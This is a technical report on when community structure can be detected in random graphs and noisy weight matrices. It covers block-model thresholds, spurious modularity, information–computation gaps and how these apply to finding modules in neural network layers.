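McDiarmid and Skerman use contiguity to get a weaker result that holds for any fixed d above 1. They set a = d + √d and b = d − √d, which puts the block model exactly at the threshold, dλ² = 1, and gives its planted partition a modularity of 1/(2√d). The contiguity with the groupless random graph that makes weak groups undetectable still holds at this threshold, so almost every groupless graph must also contain a bisection with about the same modularity.

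With more groups the inflation is smaller. Reichardt and Bornholdt list constants for up to ten equal groups, and with q groups λ equals Qq/(q − 1). Applying the same steps to their constants gives these values for a groupless graph (the row for two groups uses P):

| Groups | Highest modularity, times √d | Apparent dλ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
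| 7 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The apparent dλ² also depends on how thoroughly one searches, so two researchers could report very different values for the same groupless graph. McDiarmid and Skerman analyse a simple algorithm called Swap, which starts from an arbitrary bisection and exchanges pairs of nodes when this puts more edges inside the two halves. Over part of the density range, they guarantee that Swap reaches a modularity of about 0.2/√d, which corresponds to an apparent dλ² of only 0.16. Better algorithms get much closer to 2.33. A common choice is simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. *Local algorithms for Maximum Cut and Minimum Bisection* (2021) studies fast methods that approximate the best bisection when every node has the same large degree.

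Comparing the fitted value with 2.33 instead of 1 would avoid the false alarm but miss real groups. In a two-group block model, the planted partition has modularity λ/2, so it scores lower than the best bisection of a groupless graph whenever dλ² is below 2.33. According to Dembo and colleagues, a test based on the smallest cut falls short of the detectability threshold by at most the same factor, 4P². The planted partition may not even score best in its own graph. *Optimization on Sparse Random Hypergraphs and Spin Glasses* (2016) notes that when a − b is small, some other bisection cuts fewer edges.

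Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, compare two graphs of 5,000 nodes with d = 3. The first has no groups, yet simulated annealing finds a partition with modularity 0.391. If that partition consists of two equal halves, its apparent dλ² is about 1.8. The second graph comes from a block model with a = 5 and b = 1, so its dλ² is 4/3, and its planted partition has a modularity of only 0.333. Annealing can find a partition with higher modularity in the second graph too, but then the two graphs score about the same. Zhang and Moore conclude that comparing a graph's best modularity with the distribution of best modularity in random graphs does not appear to work. The comparison can still reveal strong groups, so a trained network that has clearly higher modularity than shuffled copies of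 itself does differ from them, but a network that doesn't may still have groups.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

According to Zhang and Moore, a random graph has many partitions that score close to the best, and these partitions are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Such disagreement does not by itself show that groups are accidental, because graphs with real groups also have many competing partitions.

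In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) consider a graph of k similar groups with few edges between them. Merging two of the groups lowers the modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for twenty groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine neighbouring groups, which is more than 500,000 for twenty groups, and many of the resulting partitions have almost as high a modularity as the best one. Sometimes merging raises the modularity. In a ring of 24 tight clusters of five nodes each, with single edges between neighbouring clusters, the modularity is 0.8674 when each cluster is its own group and 0.8712 when the clusters are merged in pairs.

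Good and colleagues also sampled about 1,200 partitions of the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes. The high-scoring partitions disagreed even about the largest groups. When they kept the nine largest groups of each partition and merged the rest, the average distance between partitions fell by 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random graph with the same degrees. On this measure, the high-scoring partitions of the real network agreed less about their large groups than those of the random graph.

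Partitions with nearly equal modularity can differ widely in the number of groups as well as in their members. For a network of 75,888 users of the review site Epinions, Zhang and Moore report one partition with four groups and a modularity of 0.429. Louvain, a popular fast algorithm that merges groups step by step, produced 949 groups with a modularity of 0.430.

An algorithm that returns the same partition every time hides this problem. Good and colleagues give spectral partitioning and greedy methods as examples. Running a randomized algorithm repeatedly helps, but it can still understate how much the partitions differ. In the bacterial network, the average density of the modules varied less than half as much between Louvain's partitions as between those from simulated annealing. McDiarmid and Skerman add that changing a few edges barely affects the highest modularity but can completely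 change which partition achieves it.

### Averaging over partitions

Zhang and Moore look for what many good partitions have in common instead of choosing the best one. They give each partition a weight of e^(βmQ), where Q is its modularity, m is the number of edges and β controls how strongly the weighting favours high modularity. At β = 0 all partitions count equally, and at very large β only the best one matters. Belief propagation then estimates, for each node, the weighted share of partitions that put it in each group. If the partitions agree, most nodes have one group with a clearly larger share than the others.

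In a random graph with d = 3 there is no such agreement at any β. For two groups, the messages return to 1/2 when β is below 1.317, and above that they never settle, because the algorithm keeps moving between unrelated partitions. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with a = 5 and b = 1, by contrast, the messages settle on an informative pattern when β is between 1.07 and 2.27. Zhang and Moore therefore run their test at

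β = ln(1 + q/(√d − 1))

which is 1.317 for q = 2 and d = 3. At this value the uninformative fixed point becomes unstable, so the messages either find a pattern that the good partitions share or fail to settle. In block-model graphs the method works all the way down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold, which maximising modularity cannot do reliably.

They also ran it on random graphs with d = 4. It correctly reported one group, while Louvain and OSLOM reported more and more groups as the graphs grew. OSLOM did this even though its designers meant it to return only statistically significant communities.

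The method's formula for β assumes that the graph is random apart from its degrees and groups, and for other graphs one may have to try a range of values. Belief propagation also treats a node's neighbours as independent, which is exact only on trees. Combining the results of several runs is less reliable than this method, and Peixoto lists the idea that "consensus clustering can eliminate overfitting" among the myths of the field. Even with averaging, the threshold formula can wrongly indicate detectable groups, because belief propagation with re-estimated parameters can give a dλ² slightly above 1 when the groups are undetectable.

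### Description length

Another safeguard is to count the bits needed to describe the partition itself. Suppose someone wants to send a graph to a colleague in as few bits as possible. They can send the list of edges directly, or they can send each node's group first and then use the groups to describe the edges more briefly. The *description length* of a partition is the total number of bits for the groups and the edges. A partition counts as evidence of structure only if this total is smaller than the number of bits needed to send the edges directly.

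This is equivalent to Bayesian inference. Peixoto writes the probability of a partition b, given a graph A, as

P(b | A) = P(A | b) P(b) / P(A)

The description length is −log₂ P(A | b) − log₂ P(b), so the most probable partition has the shortest description. *20 years of network community detection* (2022) mentions a variant of the block model that fixes the numbers of edges between groups instead of their probabilities and leads to the same kind of method.

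The accidental bisection of the graph with 10,000 nodes fails this test. Because 74% of the edges are inside the halves instead of 50%, knowing the halves saves about 0.175 bits per edge, or 8,800 bits in total. But it takes about 10,000 bits to say which half each node is in. In general, for large d, a bisection saves about dλ²/(4 ln 2) bits per node and costs one bit per node. It therefore pays only if dλ² is above 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, and the best bisection of a groupless graph reaches only 2.33. (This calculation, too, is this text's own, and it ignores small costs such as stating the edge rates.)

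By the same calculation, the planted partition of a block model with dλ² between 1 and 2.77 does not shorten the message either, although belief propagation can recover the groups better than chance. Failing to shorten the message is therefore weak evidence against groups when the signal is near the threshold, although a shorter message is good evidence for them. Sampling many partitions from P(b | A), which Peixoto describes as the alternative to maximising it, avoids relying on a single partition.

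### Held-out edges

The simplest safeguard to explain is to find the groups using some of the edges and test them on the rest. Suppose a random half of the edges in the graph with 10,000 nodes is set aside. By the large-d formula, the best bisection found from the remaining edges keeps about 84% of them within the two halves of the nodes. The held-out edges had no influence on the search, so only about 50% of them fall within those halves, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and they show no evidence of groups.

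Held-out edges also give a fairer estimate of λ for the threshold formula, though it tends to be too low. A fitted partition puts some nodes in the wrong group, so fewer of the held-out edges fall within its groups than would fall within the true ones. Splitting the edges also makes real groups harder to find, because it reduces d while leaving λ unchanged. If the search uses only half of the edges, two real groups need a dλ² above 2 in the full graph to be recoverable. Holding back a tenth of the edges would weaken the search much less but make the test noisier.

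*Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network* (2025) formalizes this approach and gives valid confidence intervals for the connection rates within and between estimated groups. The method assumes that the edges are independent and that their probability distribution belongs to a known family, but not that the graph comes from a block model or that true groups exist. Training adjusts a neural network's weights jointly, so a random subset of the weights may not be independent of the rest, and the intervals are then not guaranteed to be valid.

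## Five or more groups: present, but out of reach of fast methods

With two groups, a search that fails below dλ² = 1 fails because the edges don't contain enough information. But in some block models with five or more groups and dλ² below 1, a computer with unlimited time could recover the groups better than chance, while no known fast algorithm can. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Researchers call this an *information–computation gap*.

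The standard example of such a gap is a hidden clique, a set of nodes that all have edges to one another inside an otherwise random graph. *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (Kireeva and Bandeira, 2025) reports that brute-force search can find a clique of slightly more than 2 log n nodes, while the known fast algorithms need about √n. In a graph of a million nodes where half of all pairs have an edge, these sizes are about 40 and 1,000 nodes.

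### Trying every partition

The slow algorithm in *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* goes through every division of the nodes into q groups and stops at the first one that has about the expected numbers of edges within and between groups. There are about 10⁷⁰ ways to assign 100 nodes to five groups, so nobody could run it on a graph of useful size. The point is to find out what the edges determine. The proof counts the partitions that have the right edge numbers but are unrelated to the planted one. The expected number of these goes to zero when

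d > 2q ln q / [ (1 + (q − 1)λ) ln(1 + (q − 1)λ) + (q − 1)(1 − λ) ln(1 − λ) ]

Any partition that passes the check must then resemble the planted one.

Suppose there are 100 groups and λ is 0.1, so that about 11% of a node's edges lead to its own group instead of the 1% expected by chance. By this formula, exhaustive search works once nodes have about 55 edges each. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is 100 edges. The same paper proves that no method works below 2 ln(q − 1) / ((q − 1)λ²), which is about 9 edges. Its bounds leave open whether any method works between 9 and 55 edges.

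When λ is small and positive, the condition for exhaustive search becomes roughly dλ² > 4 ln q/(q − 1). The right-hand side is 1.02 for ten groups and 0.96 for eleven, so the bound from this argument is below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, dλ² = 1, only for eleven or more groups.

Five groups are enough if edges are rarer within groups than between them, which makes λ negative. In the extreme case there are no edges within groups, and the planted partition is a colouring of the graph in which neighbours always have different colours. Then λ = −1/(q − 1), and the Kesten–Stigum threshold is at d = (q − 1)², or 16 for five colours. But a random graph without a planted colouring almost never has a five-colouring if d is above about 14.4. Between 14.4 and 16, the existence of a five-colouring would therefore show that someone planted it, although finding one might take exponential time. With ten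 colours the range is much wider, from about 44 to 81.

### Between two groups and eleven

Claims about modules concern the case with more edges inside groups than between them, where the results are less complete. Abbe and Sandon (2015), in *Detection in the stochastic block model with multiple clusters*, proved that a fast algorithm succeeds above the Kesten–Stigum threshold for every fixed number of groups. The algorithm starts from random guesses. If 10,000 nodes from two groups are split at random, the first half typically contains about one percentage point more of one group than of the other. The algorithm passes the guesses along the edges, as belief propagation does, but stops them from circulating around short cycles. Above the threshold, each round amplifies this chance difference faster than the noise, and the difference becomes detectable after a number of rounds proportional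 to log n, where n is the number of nodes.

Abbe and Sandon also found a slow method that works below the threshold with only four groups, when degrees are low and there are fewer edges inside groups than between them. It picks at random among all partitions with the right numbers of edges inside and between groups. A more careful count of the bad partitions shows that it usually picks a good one.

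Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, proved that three or four groups leave no gap if d exceeds some constant, which they do not compute. In that case, no algorithm does better than chance at or below the threshold. They left small d open for three groups. For five or more groups, they proved that on a tree where labels are copied from parent to child, distant labels still carry information about the root at some values of dλ² below 1. Adding up those labels no longer helps recover the root at these values, but other functions of them do. They treat this as evidence that the same holds in graphs.

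The table shows whether unlimited computing time is known to help below dλ² = 1. "Yes" means it helps for some values of d and λ.

| Groups | More edges within groups | More edges between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | No, at large d | No, at large d |
| 4 | No, at large d | Yes at some small d, no at large d |
| 5 to 10 | Yes on trees, conjectured for graphs | Yes |
| 11 or more | Yes | Yes |

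### A correct answer that the algorithms don't reach

Ghandali simulated five groups in graphs of 50,000 nodes, with a = 1 and a larger b, and ran belief propagation once from the true labels and once from random messages. At dλ² = 0.88, the run from the true labels reached an overlap of 0.815, while the random start reached 0.217, close to the 0.20 expected from guessing. At 0.95 the overlaps were 0.906 and 0.238. At 1.00 both runs reached 0.927.

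Slightly below the threshold, the algorithm therefore has a stable fixed point close to the true labelling. If nearly all of a node's neighbours have correct labels, the algorithm corrects that node's label too. But the uninformative fixed point is also stable, and the algorithm converges to it from a random start.

Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each node's label given the labels of the others, showed the same pattern. At dλ² = 0.9, a run started from the true labels stayed near an overlap of 0.78 for 30,000 sweeps through the graph, while a run started from random labels stayed near 0.21. At dλ² = 0.6, even the run started from the true labels decayed to chance within about 1,000 sweeps.

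Even when the true labelling is stable, exhaustive search might fail, because unrelated partitions might fit the edges equally well. By this report's calculation from the formula of Abbe and Sandon, exhaustive search in graphs with five groups and a = 1 provably succeeds only when dλ² is above about 0.995, which excludes the runs at 0.88 and 0.95. The difference between a stable labelling and a provably successful search is clearer in colouring with five colours. The true colouring becomes stable at about 12.8 edges per node, exhaustive search provably works from about 14.4, and fast methods work from 16.

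The Gibbs sampler also failed well above the threshold. At dλ² = 1.5, belief propagation recovered the groups in about 50 rounds, but the sampler still did no better than chance after 30,000 sweeps. It stayed trapped until dλ² was somewhere between 2 and 3. Ghandali notes that this agrees with an earlier analysis of simulated annealing, which researchers often use to maximise modularity. If such a search finds no groups, there may still be groups that other fast methods would find.

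### The evidence that no fast method exists

Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm fails in the gap. Kireeva and Bandeira describe such a proof as currently out of reach, so researchers instead prove that large classes of algorithms fail. The sharpest results concern *low-degree polynomials*.

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if nodes i and j have an edge and 0 otherwise. Many graph statistics are polynomials in these variables. For example, the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3, the sum of YᵢⱼYⱼₖYᵢₖ over all triples of nodes. Counting longer cycles or walks requires higher degrees, and polynomials of degree about log n can approximate most spectral methods and a simplified form of belief propagation.

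To measure how well such polynomials recover groups, Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, take two nodes and set x = 1 − 1/q if they share a group and x = −1/q if they don't. The best polynomial f of degree at most D then has the score

Corr = max E[f x] / √( E[f²] E[x²] )

where E is the average over graphs and labels. A score of 1 means perfect knowledge of whether the two nodes belong together, and 0 means none. Below the threshold, if q is smaller than √n by at least a small power of n, the score is at most a constant times √(q/n). It therefore vanishes in large graphs, and this remains true when D is as large as a small power of n. Above the threshold, degrees of order log n already give a score that does not vanish.

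This theorem is about polynomials. Extending it to all fast algorithms requires a conjecture that if polynomials of degree D fail, so does every "robust" algorithm with a running time of about nᴰ. Li notes that the general conjecture has counterexamples, but still considers the framework valuable for predicting which problems are hard. Chin and colleagues also acknowledge the framework's limits, but regard the block model as one of the core problems on which researchers have tested it most. For a fixed number of groups, the framework's predictions match the best known algorithms. An algorithm that no low-degree polynomial can approximate could still break the barrier.

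Other evidence comes from different classes of algorithms, from the geometry of the set of good solutions, and from reductions that show one random problem to be at least as hard as another. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) explains that low-degree bounds are closely related to several of these approaches, so agreement between them is not entirely independent confirmation.

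Many hardness results in computer science rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. The low-degree theorems do not assume this hypothesis. They also concern typical random graphs, and Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) point out in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* that worst-case notions such as P and NP are not suited to proving hardness for such graphs.

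If the hypothesis is false, a faster method than exhaustive search would exist. In a sparse graph with a fixed number of groups, one can rewrite the search for a partition with the right edge numbers as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to n. (This argument is this report's own.) Some algorithm would then solve it in 2 to the power o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n, instead of about qⁿ. That would be much faster, but it would not by itself give a polynomial running time, so the gap would remain.

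### More than √n groups

The Kesten–Stigum threshold no longer limits fast methods when the number of groups exceeds about √n. Chin and colleagues found a fast algorithm that works below the threshold in this range by counting non-backtracking walks between pairs of nodes.

Many small groups can be easier to find in this way. Suppose a graph has a million nodes with 100 edges each, in 15,849 groups of about 63 nodes. With λ = 0.05, about 5 of a node's 100 edges lead to its own group, and dλ² is only 0.25. Two random nodes have about 100³/10⁶ = 1 walk of three steps between them. Ghandali's formula gives two nodes in the same group about q(dλ)³/n more, which is 2 here. The random variation in the count is about 1, so the count for a single pair provides some evidence about whether the two nodes share a group. With only two groups, the excess would be 0.00025, and an algorithm would have to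 combine evidence from whole neighbourhoods.

For walks of length k, the ratio of signal to noise is

(dλ²)^(k/2) × q/√n

Below the Kesten–Stigum threshold the first factor shrinks as the walks get longer, but if q is much larger than √n, the second factor can compensate. The walks also have to be long enough to reach most of a group, which requires (dλ)ᵏ to be about n/q. If q = n^χ, the two requirements together give the replacement condition

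dλ^(1/χ) > 1, or equivalently λ > d^(−χ)

In the example, χ is 0.7, so λ must exceed 100^(−0.7), or about 0.04. The Kesten–Stigum threshold would require 0.1. A node therefore needs about 4 edges to its own group instead of 10.

These numbers ignore logarithmic factors. The theorem of Chin and colleagues requires dλ^(1/χ) to exceed an unspecified constant times (log d)², which could be large at d = 100. However, Ghandali found the simple condition about right in simulations on graphs of 30,000 to 300,000 nodes. For χ up to 0.7, walk counting began to identify a fifth of a node's group when λd^χ was between 0.88 and 1.36. The prediction was less accurate at χ = 0.8, where groups had only about ten members.

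Carpentier and colleagues proved that low-degree polynomials fail below the new threshold at any density, again up to logarithmic factors. They also found that walk counting is the best approach only in sparse graphs. When the probability of an edge between groups is about 1/√n, or about 1,000 edges per node in a graph of a million nodes, counting triangles works down to the new threshold. Other densities require counting more complicated patterns. A standard spectral method may therefore miss many small groups that another fast method could find, which could affect analyses that divide the neurons of a Llama model into thousands of groups.

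Even the new threshold leaves a gap between fast methods and exhaustive search. Chin and colleagues proved that when the number of groups grows with n, exhaustive search succeeds if dλ is above 14, and no method succeeds if dλ is below 1. With many groups, dλ is roughly the number of neighbours a node has in its own group, so 14 such neighbours are enough for exhaustive search however many other edges the node has. When there are fewer than √n groups, fast methods need about √d such neighbours, or 100 if each node has 10,000 edges.

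### When a search for small modules fails

Suppose a graph of 1,000 nodes has 20 equal modules and 10 edges per node, and 30% of each node's edges stay inside its module. That is six times the 5% expected by chance, and it would be natural to call such a graph modular. But λ is only 0.26 and dλ² is 0.69, so fast methods should mostly fail to find the modules. The planted partition has a modularity of 0.25, while the best accidental partition of a groupless graph with the same density reaches about 0.31. (These figures, like the counts below, are this text's own calculations from the block model.)

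A clustering algorithm could therefore fail on this graph even if the modules are present. Its failure would be reasonable evidence against much stronger modules, with dλ² several times larger than 1. Real modules may also be easier to find than these, because they can differ in size and in how many edges their nodes have.

Counting triangles could still reveal that groups exist. The modules raise the expected number from about 167 to about 224, a difference of more than four standard deviations. A graph that connects neurons only between adjacent layers has no triangles, so one would have to count longer cycles.

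The barrier also applies only to searching for a partition. Checking a candidate partition obtained from other evidence, such as ablation, is easy. In this example, about 1,500 of the 5,000 edges would fall inside the correct modules, compared with about 250 for a partition unrelated to the edges. Partial knowledge can also help. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* mentions an earlier result that, when the number of groups grows with the graph, knowing the groups of even a vanishing share of the nodes can make the rest detectable.

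## A weight matrix with planted blocks: thresholds for weighted and dense graphs

The thresholds so far are for graphs in which an edge is either present or absent. A fully connected layer connects every input neuron to every output neuron, so any groups have to show in the weights. The theory extends to weights, but the threshold then depends on how much the weights vary and on whether the method transforms them before looking for groups.

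### Random weights on the edges

Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, take the block model with two equal groups and give every edge a random weight. They look for the groups in the leading eigenvector of the modularity matrix, whose entries are the edge weights minus the weights one would expect from the total strength of each node's edges. Let k_in and k_out be the mean numbers of neighbours a node has inside and outside its group, and w_in and w_out the weights of those edges. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average, define

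S = k_in⟨w_in⟩ − k_out⟨w_out⟩

V = k_in⟨w_in²⟩ + k_out⟨w_out²⟩

The leading eigenvalue is then approximately S + V/S, where S is the extra weight a node has inside its group and V reflects random variation. As the groups become less distinct, S falls and so does the eigenvalue. Once S is small enough, the formula gives a larger eigenvalue as S falls further, which has no physical meaning. Radicchi and colleagues place the threshold at the point where the eigenvalue stops falling and starts to rise.

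If the weights have the same distribution inside and between groups, the turning point is at S² = V. In terms of d and λ, the method then finds the groups when

dλ² > ⟨w²⟩ / ⟨w⟩²

The right-hand side equals 1 plus the square of the ratio between the weights' standard deviation and their mean. If all weights are equal, it is 1 and the condition reduces to the Kesten–Stigum threshold. The last column of the table shows the corresponding share of edges that must fall inside the groups when nodes average 128 edges.

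| Weights | dλ² needed | Share of edges inside |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 54.4% |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 1.2 | 54.8% |
| Geometric, mean 5 | 1.8 | 55.9% |
| Exponential, any mean | 2 | 56.3% |
| +1 or −1, with 75% positive | 4 | 58.8% |

Exponentially distributed weights double the method's threshold for dλ². Radicchi and colleagues report this as a factor of √2 because they measure k_in − k_out, which must exceed √(2d) instead of √d. Signed weights raise the threshold much more when the positive and negative ones nearly cancel, since the signal depends on their mean.

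In simulations with two groups of 1,024 nodes and 128 edges per node, the eigenvalue followed the formula closely, and the method found the groups only beyond the predicted thresholds, apart from some finite-size deviations. Equal, Poisson and exponential weights had the same order of difficulty for the Leiden algorithm, a popular way to maximise modularity, with both 2 and 16 groups.

Weights unrelated to the groups act as noise, and Radicchi and colleagues point out that ignoring them would make more groups detectable. They also consider graphs whose edges are placed independently of the groups but whose weights are larger inside groups. Exponential weights again raise the threshold by a factor of about √2, compared with weights that have one fixed value inside groups and another between them.

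Graphs of correlations, such as the activity graphs of attention heads, come close to this fixed-value case. With 10,000 independent samples, the random error in a correlation is at most about 0.01. The theory assumes independent weights, but the entries of a correlation matrix depend on one another. Radicchi and colleagues report that their predictions nevertheless agree closely with numerical results.

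They derived all these thresholds for spectral modularity and believe that the thresholds also limit any other method, as in unweighted graphs. This can't be right in general. Suppose each node has 128 edges placed without regard to the groups, and edges have weight 1.05 inside a group and 0.95 between groups. The formula requires the two weights to differ by about 0.18, so spectral modularity fails. But the weight of a single edge shows whether it joins two members of the same group.

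### What a better use of the weights can achieve

The limit for any method was already known from work on labelled block models, in which each edge has a label that may be a category or a number. Let the labels have distribution f inside groups and g between them. With two equal groups, the quantity

s(ℓ) = (a f(ℓ) − b g(ℓ)) / (a f(ℓ) + b g(ℓ))

is the probability that an edge with label ℓ joins two members of the same group, minus the probability that it does not. Heimlicher, Lelarge and Massoulié (2012), in *Community Detection in the Labelled Stochastic Block Model*, conjectured that recovery is possible exactly when

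τ = d⟨s²⟩ > 1

where the average is over all edges. The reasoning is the same as for belief propagation without labels, except that each edge multiplies a small error by its own s(ℓ) instead of by λ. Heimlicher and colleagues proved that the uninformative fixed point becomes unstable at τ = 1 and that the corresponding problem on a tree has its threshold there too.

*Reconstruction in the Labeled Stochastic Block Model* (Lelarge, Massoulié and Xu, 2015) proved that no method works when τ is below 1. The paper's guarantees for its own algorithms required a much stronger signal, such as τ above 64 ln 2 (about 44) for minimum bisection. *Non-backtracking spectra of weighted inhomogeneous random graphs* (Stephan and Massoulié, 2020) closed this gap with a non-backtracking matrix that weights each edge by s(ℓ).

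The average of s over all edges is λ, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so τ is at least dλ². Labels therefore never make the groups harder to find for a method that uses them well. If the labels carry no information, s(ℓ) equals λ for every edge, and the best method ignores them. The factor √2 for exponential weights therefore comes from using raw weights, and the groups remain detectable down to dλ² = 1. In the example with weights of 1.05 and 0.95, s is 1 or −1 and τ is 128.

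Radicchi and colleagues' condition still essentially holds for a method whose weights are already chosen. Stephan and Massoulié proved that the non-backtracking matrix reveals the groups when S² > V for any bounded weights, provided no single weight is too large. *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016) had conjectured a similar rule for any function that turns labels into weights.

The best weighting can differ a lot from the raw one. Suppose the probability of an edge doesn't depend on the groups, 90% of edges are positive, and positive edges are slightly more common inside groups. By this text's calculation from τ, the best method gives a negative edge nine times the weight of a positive one, because negative edges are rarer and each carries more information about the groups. With 128 edges per node, the shares of positive edges inside and between groups must differ by 5.3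 percentage points for this method to detect the groups, compared with 8.8 for raw signs. But finding the best weighting generally requires knowing a, b, f and g, which nobody knows for a trained network.

### A pattern in a noisy matrix

A dense layer is easier to treat as a matrix in which a regular pattern is mixed with random noise. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions. The singular values of a large noise matrix form a bulk, as the eigenvalues of a random graph do. A block pattern adds only a few more singular values, because all the neurons in a group share the same pattern. These values leave the bulk only if the pattern is strong enough, a threshold effect called the *Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition*.

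Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out the transition for rectangular matrices. Take an n × m matrix of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/m, where n is at most m, and let c = n/m. The bulk ends at 1 + √c. Adding a pattern whose single non-zero singular value is θ produces an outlier at

√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ

if θ is above c^(1/4). Otherwise the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, and its singular vectors are unrelated to the pattern. For a square matrix the threshold is θ = 1, the bulk ends at 2 and the outlier is at θ + 1/θ. The squared cosine of the angle between the observed singular vector and the planted one is then 1 − 1/θ², which rises from 0 at the threshold towards 1.

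Dividing the adjacency matrix of a two-group graph with many edges per node by √d gives θ = λ√d, so the condition is again dλ² > 1. According to *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (Feldman, 2023), the same threshold holds for non-Gaussian noise if the entries are independent with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, which limits how often very large entries occur.

### A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs

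The calculations for this layer and its variants are original to this report. They use the formulas above, which are exact only for very large matrices with independent noise.

Divide the inputs into two halves and the outputs into two halves, and pair each half of the inputs with a half of the outputs. Weights between paired halves have mean +μ, the other weights have mean −μ, and all have independent noise with standard deviation σ. The pattern has the singular value μ√(nm), which is 256μ. The bulk ends at σ(√n + √m), or 32σ. The formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives an outlier when

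μ/σ > (nm)^(−1/4) = (256 × 256)^(−1/4) = 1/16

For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096, which is closer to the size found in large language models, the threshold is 1/64.

These patterns are weak at the threshold, where they account for about 0.4% of the variance of the weights in the smaller layer and 0.02% in the larger one. With Gaussian noise, 52.5% of the weights between paired halves are positive in the smaller layer and 50.6% in the larger one, compared with 50% without the pattern.

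Recovery improves quickly above the threshold. In the smaller layer, if μ is 10% above the threshold, the signs of the singular vectors put about 68% of the neurons in the correct half. If μ is σ/8, twice the threshold, the outlier is at 40σ and the signs place about 96% of the neurons correctly.

Comparing the μ/σ measured from a fitted partition with 1/16 can suggest modules where there are none. In a layer of pure noise, splitting the neurons by the signs of the top singular vectors gives an apparent μ/σ of about 0.08, which is above the threshold. The same selection effect gives the best bisection of a graph without groups an apparent dλ² of 2.33. The top singular value is a safer guide because it stays near 32σ in pure noise.

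Checking a candidate partition is again much easier than finding one. At the threshold for finding the halves, the sum of all weights, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the correct halves, is 16 standard deviations from zero in the smaller layer and 64 in the larger one.

### Patterns in the size of the weights

The ±μ pattern concerns the sign of the connections, but modules are usually defined by connection strength, and Filan and colleagues build their graphs from absolute weights. Suppose instead that all weights are Gaussian with mean zero, with standard deviation σ(1 + δ) between paired halves and σ(1 − δ) elsewhere.

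The raw matrix then has no outlier, however large δ is. At δ = 1, the layer consists of two separate networks, yet the only effect on its singular values is that the bulk extends to 45σ. Stephan and Massoulié's theorem for sparse graphs explains why. Outliers come from the matrix of mean weights, which is zero here, while the second moments of the weights only set the width of the bulk.

Taking absolute values turns the difference in size into a difference in mean. For a Gaussian weight with standard deviation σ, the absolute value has mean 0.798σ and standard deviation 0.603σ. The pattern therefore has strength 0.798δσ against noise of 0.603σ, a ratio of 1.32δ. Setting this ratio equal to 1/16 gives a threshold of δ ≈ 0.047, compared with about 0.012 in the 4,096 × 4,096 layer.

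Squaring the weights does slightly better, with a threshold of 0.044 in the smaller layer. *Fundamental limits of Non-Linear Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2024) gives a general method for choosing such a transformation. The method replaces each entry with a measure of how much the entry's probability would change if a weak signal were present. This is provably the best choice for finding the pattern spectrally. For Gaussian weights that differ in size, the measure is proportional to the squared weight minus a constant.

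Turning every weight larger than 2σ in absolute value into an edge and dropping the rest leaves each neuron with about 12 edges. The ordinary Kesten–Stigum number of the resulting graph reaches 1 at δ ≈ 0.06. Discarding 95% of the weights, and the exact sizes of the others, raises the threshold by only about a third. Because the graph is sparse, one would need belief propagation or the non-backtracking matrix to get close to that threshold.

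Taking absolute values can also destroy a pattern. In the ±μ layer, weights with mean μ and weights with mean −μ have the same distribution of absolute values, so the pattern is lost. If the mean is μ between paired halves and zero elsewhere, the raw matrix shows an outlier once μ exceeds 0.125σ, but the matrix of absolute values shows one only above about 0.45σ. Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for symmetric matrices in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models*. If the function applied to each entry doesn't respond to a weak signal to first order, the transformed matrix contains a higher power of the original pattern, and the signal must be stronger to produce an outlier, by a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. For absolute values with Gaussian noise, that power is 2, and squaring each entry in a pattern of +1s and −1s leaves only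 1s.

Setting negative weights to zero is much less harmful to a ±μ pattern. Feldman shows that under Gaussian noise this step multiplies the threshold by √(2(π − 1)/π), an increase of about 17%.

Absolute values also have a positive mean, which adds an outlier that is not a module. In the smaller layer, this outlier is at about 204σ whether or not there are groups. Feldman removes this kind of outlier by subtracting each column's mean. After that step, analyzing absolute weights can reveal groups that differ in connection strength, and analyzing raw weights can reveal groups that differ in sign, but neither analysis rules out the other kind of group.

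### Bipartite layers

A layer is a bipartite graph, with edges only between its inputs and its outputs. If the two sides have different sizes, n and m, the threshold is (nm)^(−1/4). A layer with 256 neurons on one side and 4,096 on the other has a threshold of 1/32.

The small side is easier to label, though, because each of its 256 neurons has 4,096 weights that provide evidence about its group, while each of the 4,096 neurons on the large side has only 256. If μ/σ is 1/16 in this layer, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas give a squared cosine of 0.88 on the small side and 0.47 on the large side, which corresponds to correct labels for 99.7% and 83% of the neurons.

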